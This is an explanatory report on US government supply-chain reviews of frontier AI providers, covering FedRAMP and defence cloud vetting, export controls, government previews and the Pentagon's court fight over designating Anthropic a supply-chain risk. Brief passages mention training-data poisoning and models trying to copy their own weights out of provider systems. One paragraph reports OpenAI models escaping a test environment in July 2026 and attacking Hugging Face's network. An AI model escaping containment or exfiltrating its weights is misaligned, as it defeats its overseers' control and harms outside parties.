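# Government supply-chain reviews of frontier AI providers and their effect on when models become available

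## What a government review of an AI provider covers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the most advanced ones existing at the time. Only a handful of companies, known as providers, build them. Providers sell access to their models directly or through cloud partners, and they depend on chip makers, data centres, investors and staff. Governments examine all of these. Some reviews cover the provider itself, while others cover its models, the customers who want them, or the deals that fund them.

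In 2026 the US government used reviews of this sort to exclude Anthropic from defence work, take two of the company's models offline, and limit the launch of an OpenAI model to approved customers. People who expected to use these models lost access or had to wait. It takes some work to establish how long they waited and how much of the wait a review caused, because providers also hold models back for their own reasons.

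### The supply chain of one model

*Unpacking the AI supply chain*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti of the Bank for International Settlements, divides the AI industry into five layers: hardware, cloud computing, training data, models, and applications. In the hardware layer, Nvidia held over 90% of the market for specialised AI chips, according to the paper's figures from early 2025. A government may worry about depending on one supplier, since a halt in supply would hit nearly every AI provider. It may also worry that someone could tamper with a chip or server in transit.

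The building is a data centre, often owned by a cloud company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had nearly three quarters of the global cloud market, by the same count. If one of them stores and runs Larch, a breakdown there or a contract dispute could cut off every user at once. The site is also a target for spies. The US research organisation RAND, in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), names theft, manipulation and misuse as growing risks for models that matter to national security, and proposes purpose-built facilities that could keep out the most capable state attackers.

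An enemy could also tamper with the data Larch learns from. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) defines data poisoning as the deliberate corruption of training data to make a system perform badly or behave incorrectly.

Training produces the weights, a very large set of numbers that determines how Larch turns a question into an answer. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that this is worse than ordinary industrial theft because many safeguards are in the weights themselves, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful thief would have reason to keep quiet, as would a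 provider embarrassed by the theft.

Employees have access that outsiders lack. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) considers insiders who steal weights or sabotage research, and models that try to copy their own weights out of the provider's systems. Knowledge of how to train a model is even harder to protect than weights. In a separate report on protecting that knowledge, RAND pointed out that a provider can keep weights on a few secure servers, while training insights leak through conversations and visible screens.

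A review also covers a provider's funding. Big technology companies supplied 67% of the funding for generative AI start-ups in 2023, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti, and some of these companies also rent computing power to those start-ups. Such a large investor might influence where a provider buys its computing power or to whom it sells. If the investor is foreign, a government may suspect that another state is backing it.

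Larch finally reaches its users through the provider's own app, a cloud company's catalogue, or another firm's product. At this stage governments worry most obviously about misuse, especially by hackers, but also about copying. Anthropic and OpenAI allege that Chinese laboratories used fraudulent accounts and proxy services to query their models on a large scale and train competing models on the answers. Governments that rely on foreign models also fear a sudden loss of service. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) argues that Britain must now take into account the US government's demonstrated power to withdraw a model. The US government is therefore one of the supply-chain risks for a British hospital or power company that relies on an American model.

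### The stages of access

The provider's own staff use Larch first, and even they may not all get access at the same time. Johnson (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, that Anthropic had limited its employees' use of a new model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

A government preview comes next, if there is one. The US version is based on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It provides for a voluntary arrangement in which officials can examine a covered frontier model for as long as 30 days before the provider releases it to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered based on their cyber capabilities, using a classified threshold.

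In a limited preview, a developer gives a few chosen customers access to a model before anyone else. Developers can do this without any government request. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology partners in April 2026 because the company judged a broad release irresponsible. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages. A limited preview alone is therefore poor evidence that officials intervened.

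At general availability, any ordinary customer can use Larch. Foreign availability may come the same day or much later. It covers foreign nationals as well as foreign countries, because an export-control order can bar a foreign national who works in the provider's American office from using the model.

A model needs separate installation and approval to run on classified networks, which are government systems for secret work. The government is often the side pushing for faster availability on these networks. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

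These stages do not have to happen in order. A bank in Lyon could use Larch for months before a US Army analyst can open it on a classified computer.

### Four kinds of review

The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, uses "supply chain" to mean the organisations, people, activities, information and resources behind AI. By that definition, almost any official question to a provider is part of a supply-chain review. The term has a much narrower meaning in US procurement law, and only one of the four kinds of review described below fits it.

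**Security vetting of a supplier** counts as a supply-chain review because officials assess whether the government can safely buy from the company. Section 4713 of title 41 of the U.S. Code defines supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate the product, so as to spy on or disrupt its use. The section covers all types of cloud services. Before an agency head can exclude a supplier, the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must jointly recommend it. The supplier normally receives notice and has 30 days to object. The agency head must then find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. In an urgent case, the agency head may act first and give notice afterwards. An agency head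 cannot exclude a supplier solely because it is foreign-owned.

The Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, also has its own power under section 3252 of title 10. DFARS's *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), a standard notice to bidders, reproduces that section's definition of supply-chain risk, which refers to what "an adversary" may do where section 4713 has "any person". The difference matters when the supplier is American. In March 2026, Anthropic became the first domestic company that the department had designated a supply-chain risk, according to Quartz (2026). Both powers govern what the government and its contractors buy, and neither stops the public from using the model.

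**Testing of a model** examines what the product can do, such as whether Larch can break into a computer network, and whether its safeguards hold. The government preview exists largely for this testing. A model that can write a working cyberattack is dangerous even if its maker is trustworthy, so these tests are supply-chain security only in a loose sense, though commentators sometimes class them that way. Tests for poisoned data or hidden functions are an exception, because those are tampering in the statute's sense. Outsiders know little about the US arrangement, which the government had still not published in mid-October 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the arrangement covers among the things nobody could establish.

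**Export control** restricts who can receive an item. The Commerce Department can bar a provider from releasing a named item to foreign countries or foreign nationals without permission, even when the provider's own security is faultless. ISACA's *When intelligence becomes a controlled capability* contrasts export control of AI with older disputes over encryption, which were about whether a technology could leave the country. A cloud model stays where it is, so the control applies to access, which users can lose overnight. This counts as a supply-chain review only in a loose sense, because it covers what foreigners obtain from a supplier, not what the government acquires.

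**Review of deals and partnerships** falls to competition authorities and the officials who screen foreign investment, who read contracts and shareholdings. Gambacorta and Shreeti give examples of the terms that interest them: as of early 2025, OpenAI had to rely exclusively on Microsoft's cloud, and Amazon's investment in Anthropic came with a similar condition. "Supply chain" here is the economists' term for the layers of an industry, and the usual worry is lock-in, much more than sabotage. Screening foreign investors is closer to supply-chain review in the strict sense, though it happens under different laws.

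### How a review costs time

A government review may delay access to a model until the review ends, as a 30-day government preview would. It may also limit access to certain users. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to customers whom officials would approve one by one (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The government may also force a provider to withdraw access that people already have, as when an export-control order led Anthropic to shut off two models that same month.

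From here on, a group's delay is the number of days between the date it would otherwise have received a model and the date it did. Suppose Larch's provider planned to release the model to trusted companies on 2 March, to everyone else, at home and abroad, on 16 March, and to classified networks on 1 May. The government takes a 30-day preview from 2 March. Officials then ask the provider to serve only approved customers until 20 April, and foreign customers need an export permission that arrives on 15 May. Meanwhile, the Department of Defense excludes the provider from its contracts.

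| Group | Planned date | Actual date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted companies | 2 March | 1 April | 30 days |
| Ordinary US customers | 16 March | 20 April | 35 days |
| Foreign customers | 16 March | 15 May | 60 days |
| Users of classified defence networks | 1 May | None | Still running |

If an export-control order then cut off the foreign customers from 1 June to 11 June, they would lose ten more days of access, this time to a service they might have begun to rely on.

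The delay is easy to calculate in this example because the planned dates are given. Real providers seldom publish theirs, and plans slip. If Larch's engineers had found on 10 March that its filters against misuse were too weak, and had needed until 13 April to repair them, ordinary customers would have waited until 13 April even without a review. The review would then have delayed them by 7 days instead of 35. An outsider who saw only the launch on 20 April could not tell which of these delays the review had caused. The review's effect is less clear if government testers were the ones who found the weak filters. The review would have caused the wait, but without it the provider might have launched, discovered the flaw a week later and withdrawn the model.

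Anthropic itself chose the six-week postponement that Johnson reported. The company judged that its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the wait could grow longer if he was still dissatisfied in January. A government preview during the same six weeks might not have delayed the release any further.

The measured delay can also understate a review's effect when the provider expects the review. A provider that has been through one 30-day preview may build the next one into its schedule. The model then launches on the planned date and the measured delay is zero, even though the review made customers wait a month.

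Providers occasionally say when they would have released a model without government intervention. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5.6 was starting that day in limited preview, at the government's request, instead of the open launch the company had planned. The Center for American Progress quotes his message in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The center is an advocacy group critical of the administration, and Altman had an obvious interest in telling disappointed customers that the decision was not his. Still, a statement made on the planned launch date is about the best evidence available of when a model would otherwise have been released.

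Nobody collected the rest of the evidence to measure delay. Vetting records show when an agency could lawfully use a service, but not when it would have bought one. Court records show which power officials used and what reasons they gave, but only for disputes that reached a judge. Release announcements and press reports give the dates when a model became available or unavailable, though the explanations in them come mostly from interested parties. Technical tests can establish whether a model had a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard, which helps in judging whether a wait was worthwhile but hardly helps in measuring its length. Regulators' inquiries reveal contract terms that companies would otherwise keep private. Release data for many models and countries can reveal a pattern of late arrival abroad, but can't establish the cause without other evidence.

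## Security vetting before an agency can use a model

Federal employees who want to use a generally available model for work usually have to wait, because US agencies may put their data only into services that have passed security checks. These routine checks apply to payroll software as well as AI, and they produce dated records.

### Four permissions

A provider needs a facility security clearance to work on classified projects. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency grants this clearance to the company rather than to a particular model. A provider that sells only to an agency such as the Department of Agriculture does not need one.

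A cloud service that handles federal data normally needs FedRAMP authorisation as well. FedRAMP is a programme of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, that saves each agency from repeating the same assessment. The provider documents how it protects data, an outside assessor checks the evidence, and FedRAMP's staff review the package and list the service in a public marketplace. The three main levels are Low, Moderate and High, depending on how much harm a breach could do. Moderate covers controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts although it is not secret. On 4 May 2026, according to FedRAMP's change log, the programme switched from levels to classes and from "authorization" to "certification". Low is now Class B, Moderate is Class C and High is Class D, with a new entry tier, Class A, below them.

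The Department of Defense has its own scale, the Impact Levels. The consultancy AIS says Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information and Level 5 covers more sensitive material, such as data directly linked to military operations. Level 6 is for secret information. The Defense Information Systems Agency grants cloud services a provisional authorisation at these levels. This lets the department's components authorise the service, but they must do so themselves, according to a Microsoft employee (wesand, 2024, *Azure OpenAI now authorized as a service at DoD IL4 and IL5*).

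The agency that wants the model gives the last permission. One of its officials reads the security package and signs an authority to operate, accepting the remaining risk for a particular use. FedRAMP approval does not replace this signature, though people often confuse the two. *FedRAMP 20x* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance software, quotes Dan Chandler of FedRAMP as telling a conference that certification is "not a blanket approval".

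### Anthropic's record

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) describes how Anthropic passed these checks, a history that neither the company nor the government disputed. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 GSA and the Department of Defense authorised Claude, Anthropic's model, at FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5. In July the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August GSA and Anthropic announced a deal to supply all three branches of government.

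Anthropic's clearance took 18 months, which is longer than a model stays current. In the 14 months from July 2025 to September 2026, the Claude models arriving in Amazon's government cloud went from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.1. But the company holds the clearance, so Anthropic did not have to spend another 18 months on each new model.

Some government users had Claude before the FedRAMP date of June 2025. Intelligence and defence agencies had used it since 2024, and the Department of Defense had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. These agencies reached it through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, whose own approvals presumably covered the work.

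Approval does not guarantee that a model will suit an agency's work or that the agency will keep access to it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this. The Department of Defense excluded Anthropic in March 2026 in a dispute over usage restrictions that had already been in force when the department granted clearance.

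### Why the cloud partner matters

A model provider can apply for approval of its own service, or it can offer its model inside a cloud that already has approval. In the second case, reviewers have already examined the cloud's buildings, networks, staff access and record-keeping, and only the model is new. For example, Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service* (2024) announced an approval "within the FedRAMP High Authorization for Azure Government". In *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2025), Amazon's cloud business, AWS, described the model as approved at FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5 within Bedrock, its service for offering AI models.

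| Provider and service | Approval | In place by |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI models in its commercial cloud | FedRAMP High | August 2023 |
| Microsoft, OpenAI models in Azure Government | FedRAMP High | 12 August 2024 |
| Microsoft, the same service | Impact Levels 4 and 5 | 3 September 2024 |
| Microsoft, OpenAI models in its Secret cloud | Impact Level 6 | February 2025 |
| Anthropic, Claude | FedRAMP High, Impact Levels 4 and 5 | June 2025 |
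| Google, Gemini on the defence portal GenAI.mil | Impact Level 5 | December 2025 |
| OpenAI, its own ChatGPT Enterprise and developer platform | FedRAMP Moderate | 27 April 2026 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Impact Level 5 | End of August 2026 |

The dates for Microsoft's commercial and Secret clouds come from Microsoft (2023, 2025). Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* gives the date for Gemini, and OpenAI (2026) announced the Moderate authorisation.

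The table lists OpenAI both through a partner and on its own. Agencies could use GPT-4o in Microsoft's government cloud, at the highest FedRAMP level, 20 months before OpenAI's own service reached Moderate. Anthropic has relied on partners even longer. By 3 November 2026, it had only begun the certification process for a service of its own (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). Relying on partners gives the big cloud companies a good deal of influence over which models the government can use, which also interests competition authorities.

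Approval still takes time even with inheritance. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI models, received its High authorisation for the government cloud nearly three years after its debut, according to Virtualization Review's *Azure OpenAI (GPT-4o) Chases Other Cloud AI Services with Federal Security Approval* (2024).

### From commercial release to government cloud

According to AI Radar, which tracks AWS announcements, Claude Opus 4.8 reached Amazon's commercial regions on 28 May 2026. It reached AWS GovCloud, the regions Amazon reserves for government work, 33 days later, on 30 June. AWS (2026) confirms the GovCloud arrival in its newsletter for the second half of June, but lists it separately from the FedRAMP High and Impact Level authorisations for other new models, so an agency that needed those approvals may have waited longer.

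It isn't clear how much of the 33-day delay vetting caused. GovCloud keeps its data inside its own boundary, so Amazon has to install the model there and find the computing capacity to run it. Amazon may also have served its larger commercial market first. But it maintains separate regions largely because government customers require them, so some of the engineering time results indirectly from the security rules. The 33 days are best read as an upper limit on the delay that vetting caused before the model arrived. They exclude any time each agency then took to give its own permission to use the model.

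Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, took longer to reach GovCloud. It was on commercial Bedrock in September 2025, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Expands Reach of Latest Claude Sonnet 'Most Intelligent' AI Model* (2025). AWS (2025) announced it for GovCloud on 10 November, at least 41 days later.

OpenAI's gap is much shorter. It released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 and to federal customers the next day, a company spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW (*OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, 2026). FedRAMP had already approved ChatGPT Enterprise, and that approval covered the new models. The Department of Health and Human Services, which offers several of the models to all its staff, still did not receive them until late July.

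A change in procedure helps explain the one-day gap. Under the older rules, a provider had to request permission before making a significant change to an approved service. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, complained in 2023 that these requests took 4 to 12 months. FedRAMP has since introduced a notification system that lets providers go ahead with a change after informing their government customers. OpenAI says it uses this system to add features.

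Even so, an agency can have the newest model and still lack tools that a private company uses with it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* promises every flagship GPT model that commercial developers can get, but lists the life science, image, speech and transcription models as not yet available. The government version's web search uses stored pages, which may be out of date.

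Defence users waited longer for ChatGPT. Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that work on a version for controlled unclassified information began in February 2026, and that in June an OpenAI official expected it in "early July". It launched at the end of August, and Fortune (2026) reported that service members could use it at Impact Level 5. This is one of the few cases with a stated target date, and the launch missed it by seven or eight weeks. Vetting, engineering or contract talks could each explain the delay.

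### What the faster track changed

In its review of the year, FedRAMP (2025) admitted that it had been "a program operating in crisis" in late 2024. Final authorisation took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. A provider could expect the whole process to take two to three years for a new service, if it found an agency to sponsor it. Only a little over 350 services had completed FedRAMP in 13 years, and nearly 90 more were waiting.

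FedRAMP (2025) reported that by June 2025 authorisation took 30 days or less from submission. GSA estimated about five weeks that summer (Nextgov/FCW, *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year*, 2025). Much of this improvement came from moving nearly all of the programme's staff onto the backlog of ordinary applications. FedRAMP 20x, a new track announced in March 2025, is supposed to keep times short by replacing long written descriptions of a service's security with automated tests.

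The 30 days cover only the last part of the process, after months of preparation and outside assessment. FedRAMP's *Getting Certified* describes them as an internal goal for an initial decision, not a guarantee, and they exclude any time the reviewers spend waiting for the provider.

On 18 August 2025 FedRAMP also began prioritizing conversational AI services for federal workers. To qualify, a service must have business features such as access controls and separation of customer data, and it must be on GSA's purchasing schedule (FedRAMP, 2025). Five large agencies must want the service, or the government's council of chief information officers must recommend it. The provider must also be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. GSA (2025) quoted its deputy administrator as saying that the faster process cut the timeline "from months to a few weeks".

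OpenAI's authorisation took longer than that. ChatGPT joined the priority list on 2 September 2025 and aimed for Low authorisation by early November, but a government shutdown halted much federal work from 1 October to 12 November. FedRAMP's marketplace entry gives 9 January 2026 as the date of certified status. This probably refers to the Low approval, because FedRAMP dates the first pilot approvals at Moderate to 6 March. OpenAI announced its Moderate authorisation on 27 April, 237 days after ChatGPT joined the list, which was still much faster than two or three years.

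The new track opened late. FedRAMP had planned to admit all providers at Low and Moderate by the end of March 2026. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) declared the track widely available in June, and applications for Classes B and C opened on 31 August, according to Fitzgerald. Perplexity, a search company whose product offers several providers' models, earned the first full Class C certification on 29 October. Its formal application therefore took at most 59 days, though it had been on the priority list since at least November 2025. OpenAI earned its Class C certification during the pilot, which had lighter requirements.

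No comparable track exists yet for the most sensitive unclassified work. On 15 October 2026, FedRAMP published proposed requirements for a Class D pilot. Until that track opens, a provider must either seek High approval for its own service through the older process or offer its model through a cloud partner that already has that approval.

### Careful vetting or current models

FedRAMP saved some of the time by asking less of its reviewers. According to FedRAMP, its board let the final review focus on giving agencies the information they needed, whereas staff had previously tried "to eliminate all risk". This is defensible if agencies then examine the risk closely themselves, but some may not. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, observed in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used and also relied on other departments' work for continuous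 monitoring.

The outside assessors are another weak point. Dudley (2026), a reporter at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, points out in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* that the assessors have a conflict of interest because the companies they assess pay them. Dudley adds that the FedRAMP office was an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. A smaller office has less capacity to check the assessors' work. Dudley also compares today's discounted AI offers to agencies with Microsoft's "free" security upgrade earlier in the decade, and warns that such offers are not really free. Perplexity charges 25 cents per agency, a price low enough to approve without much thought, but agencies may find the service hard to give up later.

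Approving a service once and adding new models later creates another problem. In July 2026, a combination of OpenAI models, including one from the GPT-5.6 series, escaped a test environment and attacked the network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said of developers with that approach to security, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". Agencies nevertheless had access to GPT-5.6 through a service that FedRAMP had approved in April, before the model was public. A slower FedRAMP review might well have missed the danger, because these reviews focus on how a service protects agency data. But a one-day gap leaves an agency almost no time to find out what has changed.

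The case against slow vetting starts with FedRAMP's admission that its requirements had pushed companies into building government versions that were "less effective, lower quality, and more expensive than their commercial counterparts". Delay widens that gap. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had needed the 12 months at the top of the Business Software Alliance's range, agencies would have received it in September 2026, the same month that AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available* (2026) announced a far newer model for GovCloud. Software companies gain from faster approval, but FedRAMP's figures support their complaint about the old system.

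The complaint is weaker for new models in services that already have approval, where the recorded gaps in 2026 were one day and 33 days. It still applies to providers entering the market on their own, and to work that needs High approval or a facility clearance. So for an established service, taking a week to examine each major new model would do agencies little harm and would answer the most serious objection to the faster track.

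The number of employees affected by any of these waits is unknown. FedRAMP said in November that agencies had used the pilot services widely, but that it lacked the data to show this in its marketplace. OpenAI's entry there lists a single authorisation letter, and in July 2026 FedRAMP stopped publishing figures on how many other agencies reuse an approval.

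## The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic in court

Officials seldom explain publicly why they distrust a supplier. But after Anthropic sued the Department of Defense in March 2026, the department had to file its internal memoranda, its emails with the company, and declarations by the official who assessed the risk. These documents record how the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that buying from a supplier endangers government systems.

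The Pentagon issued supply-chain designations against Anthropic under two different laws, and a different court examined the reasons for each. On 27 August, a federal district court in California ruled for Anthropic. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

### Two laws and two courts

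Section 3252 of title 10 grants authority to the military. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, traces it to an attack in which a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into the Defense Department's classified networks. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created section 4713 of title 41, which civilian agencies can also use.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
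|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious insertion, extraction of data, or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Defense, after a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | The agency head, after a joint recommendation by the agency's acquisition and information chiefs |
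| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | Congressional committees must receive an explanation; the statute requires no advance notice to the supplier | The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before the decision |
| Urgent cases | No separate exception | The agency head may act first and give notice as soon as practicable |
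| Scope | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons, and products bought for them | The agency's information technology, including subcontractors' work for the agency |
| Court | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

Much of the litigation depended on the wording of the first two rows. "Subvert" implies hostility, but someone can "manipulate" a product openly and for good reasons.

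Anthropic filed cases in both courts on 9 March. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed two cases because only the D.C. Circuit can review a section 4713 exclusion, but an appeals court generally cannot be the first to hear other federal claims.

### From a contract clause to an exclusion

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the defence AI portal. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.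 On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

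At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of Defense. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

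The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the official negotiating the contract with Amodei, completed a four-page risk memorandum on Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

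The department's chief information officer then ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The California court dates the order to 5 March. The D.C. Circuit dates it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's news report *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The deadline therefore passed on 1 or 2 September.

It is harder to establish when defence users stopped using Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* of 26 March barred the government from enforcing the president's order, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. But the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April left the section 4713 exclusion in force, so the Department of Defense could keep removing Claude. Around the same time, according to press reports that Anthropic submitted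 to the California court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began deploying the company's new Mythos model.

The sources also disagree about whether the contracts were cancelled. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department cancelled them soon after the March notice. But the government's lawyers later told the California court that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated, and the judgment of 27 August still refers to a version of its tools "currently in use". The September deadline for removal may therefore not be when the last defence user lost Claude.

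### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin considered the section 3252 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's directive. The government's only explanation from the time was a memorandum that Michael finished three days after the two posts. His main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. Michael wrote that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

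Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, who said that a model stays fixed once the company delivers it to the department or a main contractor. Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type. It also cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model, which the department and the cloud companies test before anyone installs it. The government offered no evidence to contradict this.

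The Pentagon's account of the danger changed. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he discussed only the risk in future updates. In the final briefs, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and that the threat was "model poisoning", a hidden change in a later version. They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

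The remaining reason was the department's distrust of the company, and Judge Lin found that much of this distrust came from Anthropic's public statements. In his memorandum, Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The department had worked with Anthropic for two years under the same two restrictions, and no document from before the dispute became public mentioned a supply-chain risk. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech.

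The judge also found a breach of due process. Anthropic had no chance to object before the government barred it, and it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. With notice, the company could have corrected the mistaken belief that Anthropic controlled deployed models.

Judge Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had insisted openly on contract terms. The department had also skipped two safeguards. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, and Michael had written the risk assessment that regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael explained that reorganisations in 2025 had moved AI assessments to his office, but nobody had amended the regulations.

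Judge Lin set the designation aside but rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also cleared several agencies of one other claim because they had taken only interim steps. Her ruling does not require the department to buy from Anthropic. The department may end its contracts with the company by lawful means and choose another provider.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

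The three judges in Washington split two to one, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joining it. At the hearing on 19 May, both had asked whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk under section 4713. Anthropic acknowledges building restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. The majority also relied on a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the operation. According to press reports that Anthropic put into the record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the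 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

Much depended on the word "manipulate", which the majority read to include any deliberate shaping of a product that may deny users some of its functions. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The absence of a kill switch did not help Anthropic either, because the company can reshape Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a replacement, and the majority thought the department could not be expected to keep using old models "trapped in amber".

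The majority accepted Hegseth's view that no less intrusive measure would work. It reasoned that the alternative was to examine every use of Claude by every main contractor, and that he could choose a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense.

Hegseth had used the urgency exception to act before hearing from Anthropic. The court did not need to decide whether this was justified, because it held that any error was harmless. Anthropic had since made its case in reply to the supporting materials the department sent on 19 March, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider. The court also rejected the due process claim because the need for speed allowed the department to hear Anthropic after the exclusion.

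The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety as free speech. But it found that the department excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term that officials considered essential, not because of its advocacy.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She interpreted "manipulate" in light of the verbs around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only acts meant to subvert and deceive. Anthropic had enforced its restrictions honestly and openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated too. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition, which is the opposite of her position, probably because it omitted a "not".

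### How both rulings can stand

The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under section 3252. That section concerns adversaries, while the law before the D.C. Circuit concerns any person, so the second law could cover Anthropic even if the first did not. Judge Lin's reading of the narrower definition could not control how the D.C. Circuit read the broader one, a task Congress had assigned to that court alone. Anthropic won most of its case in California but still could not sell to the Department of Defense.

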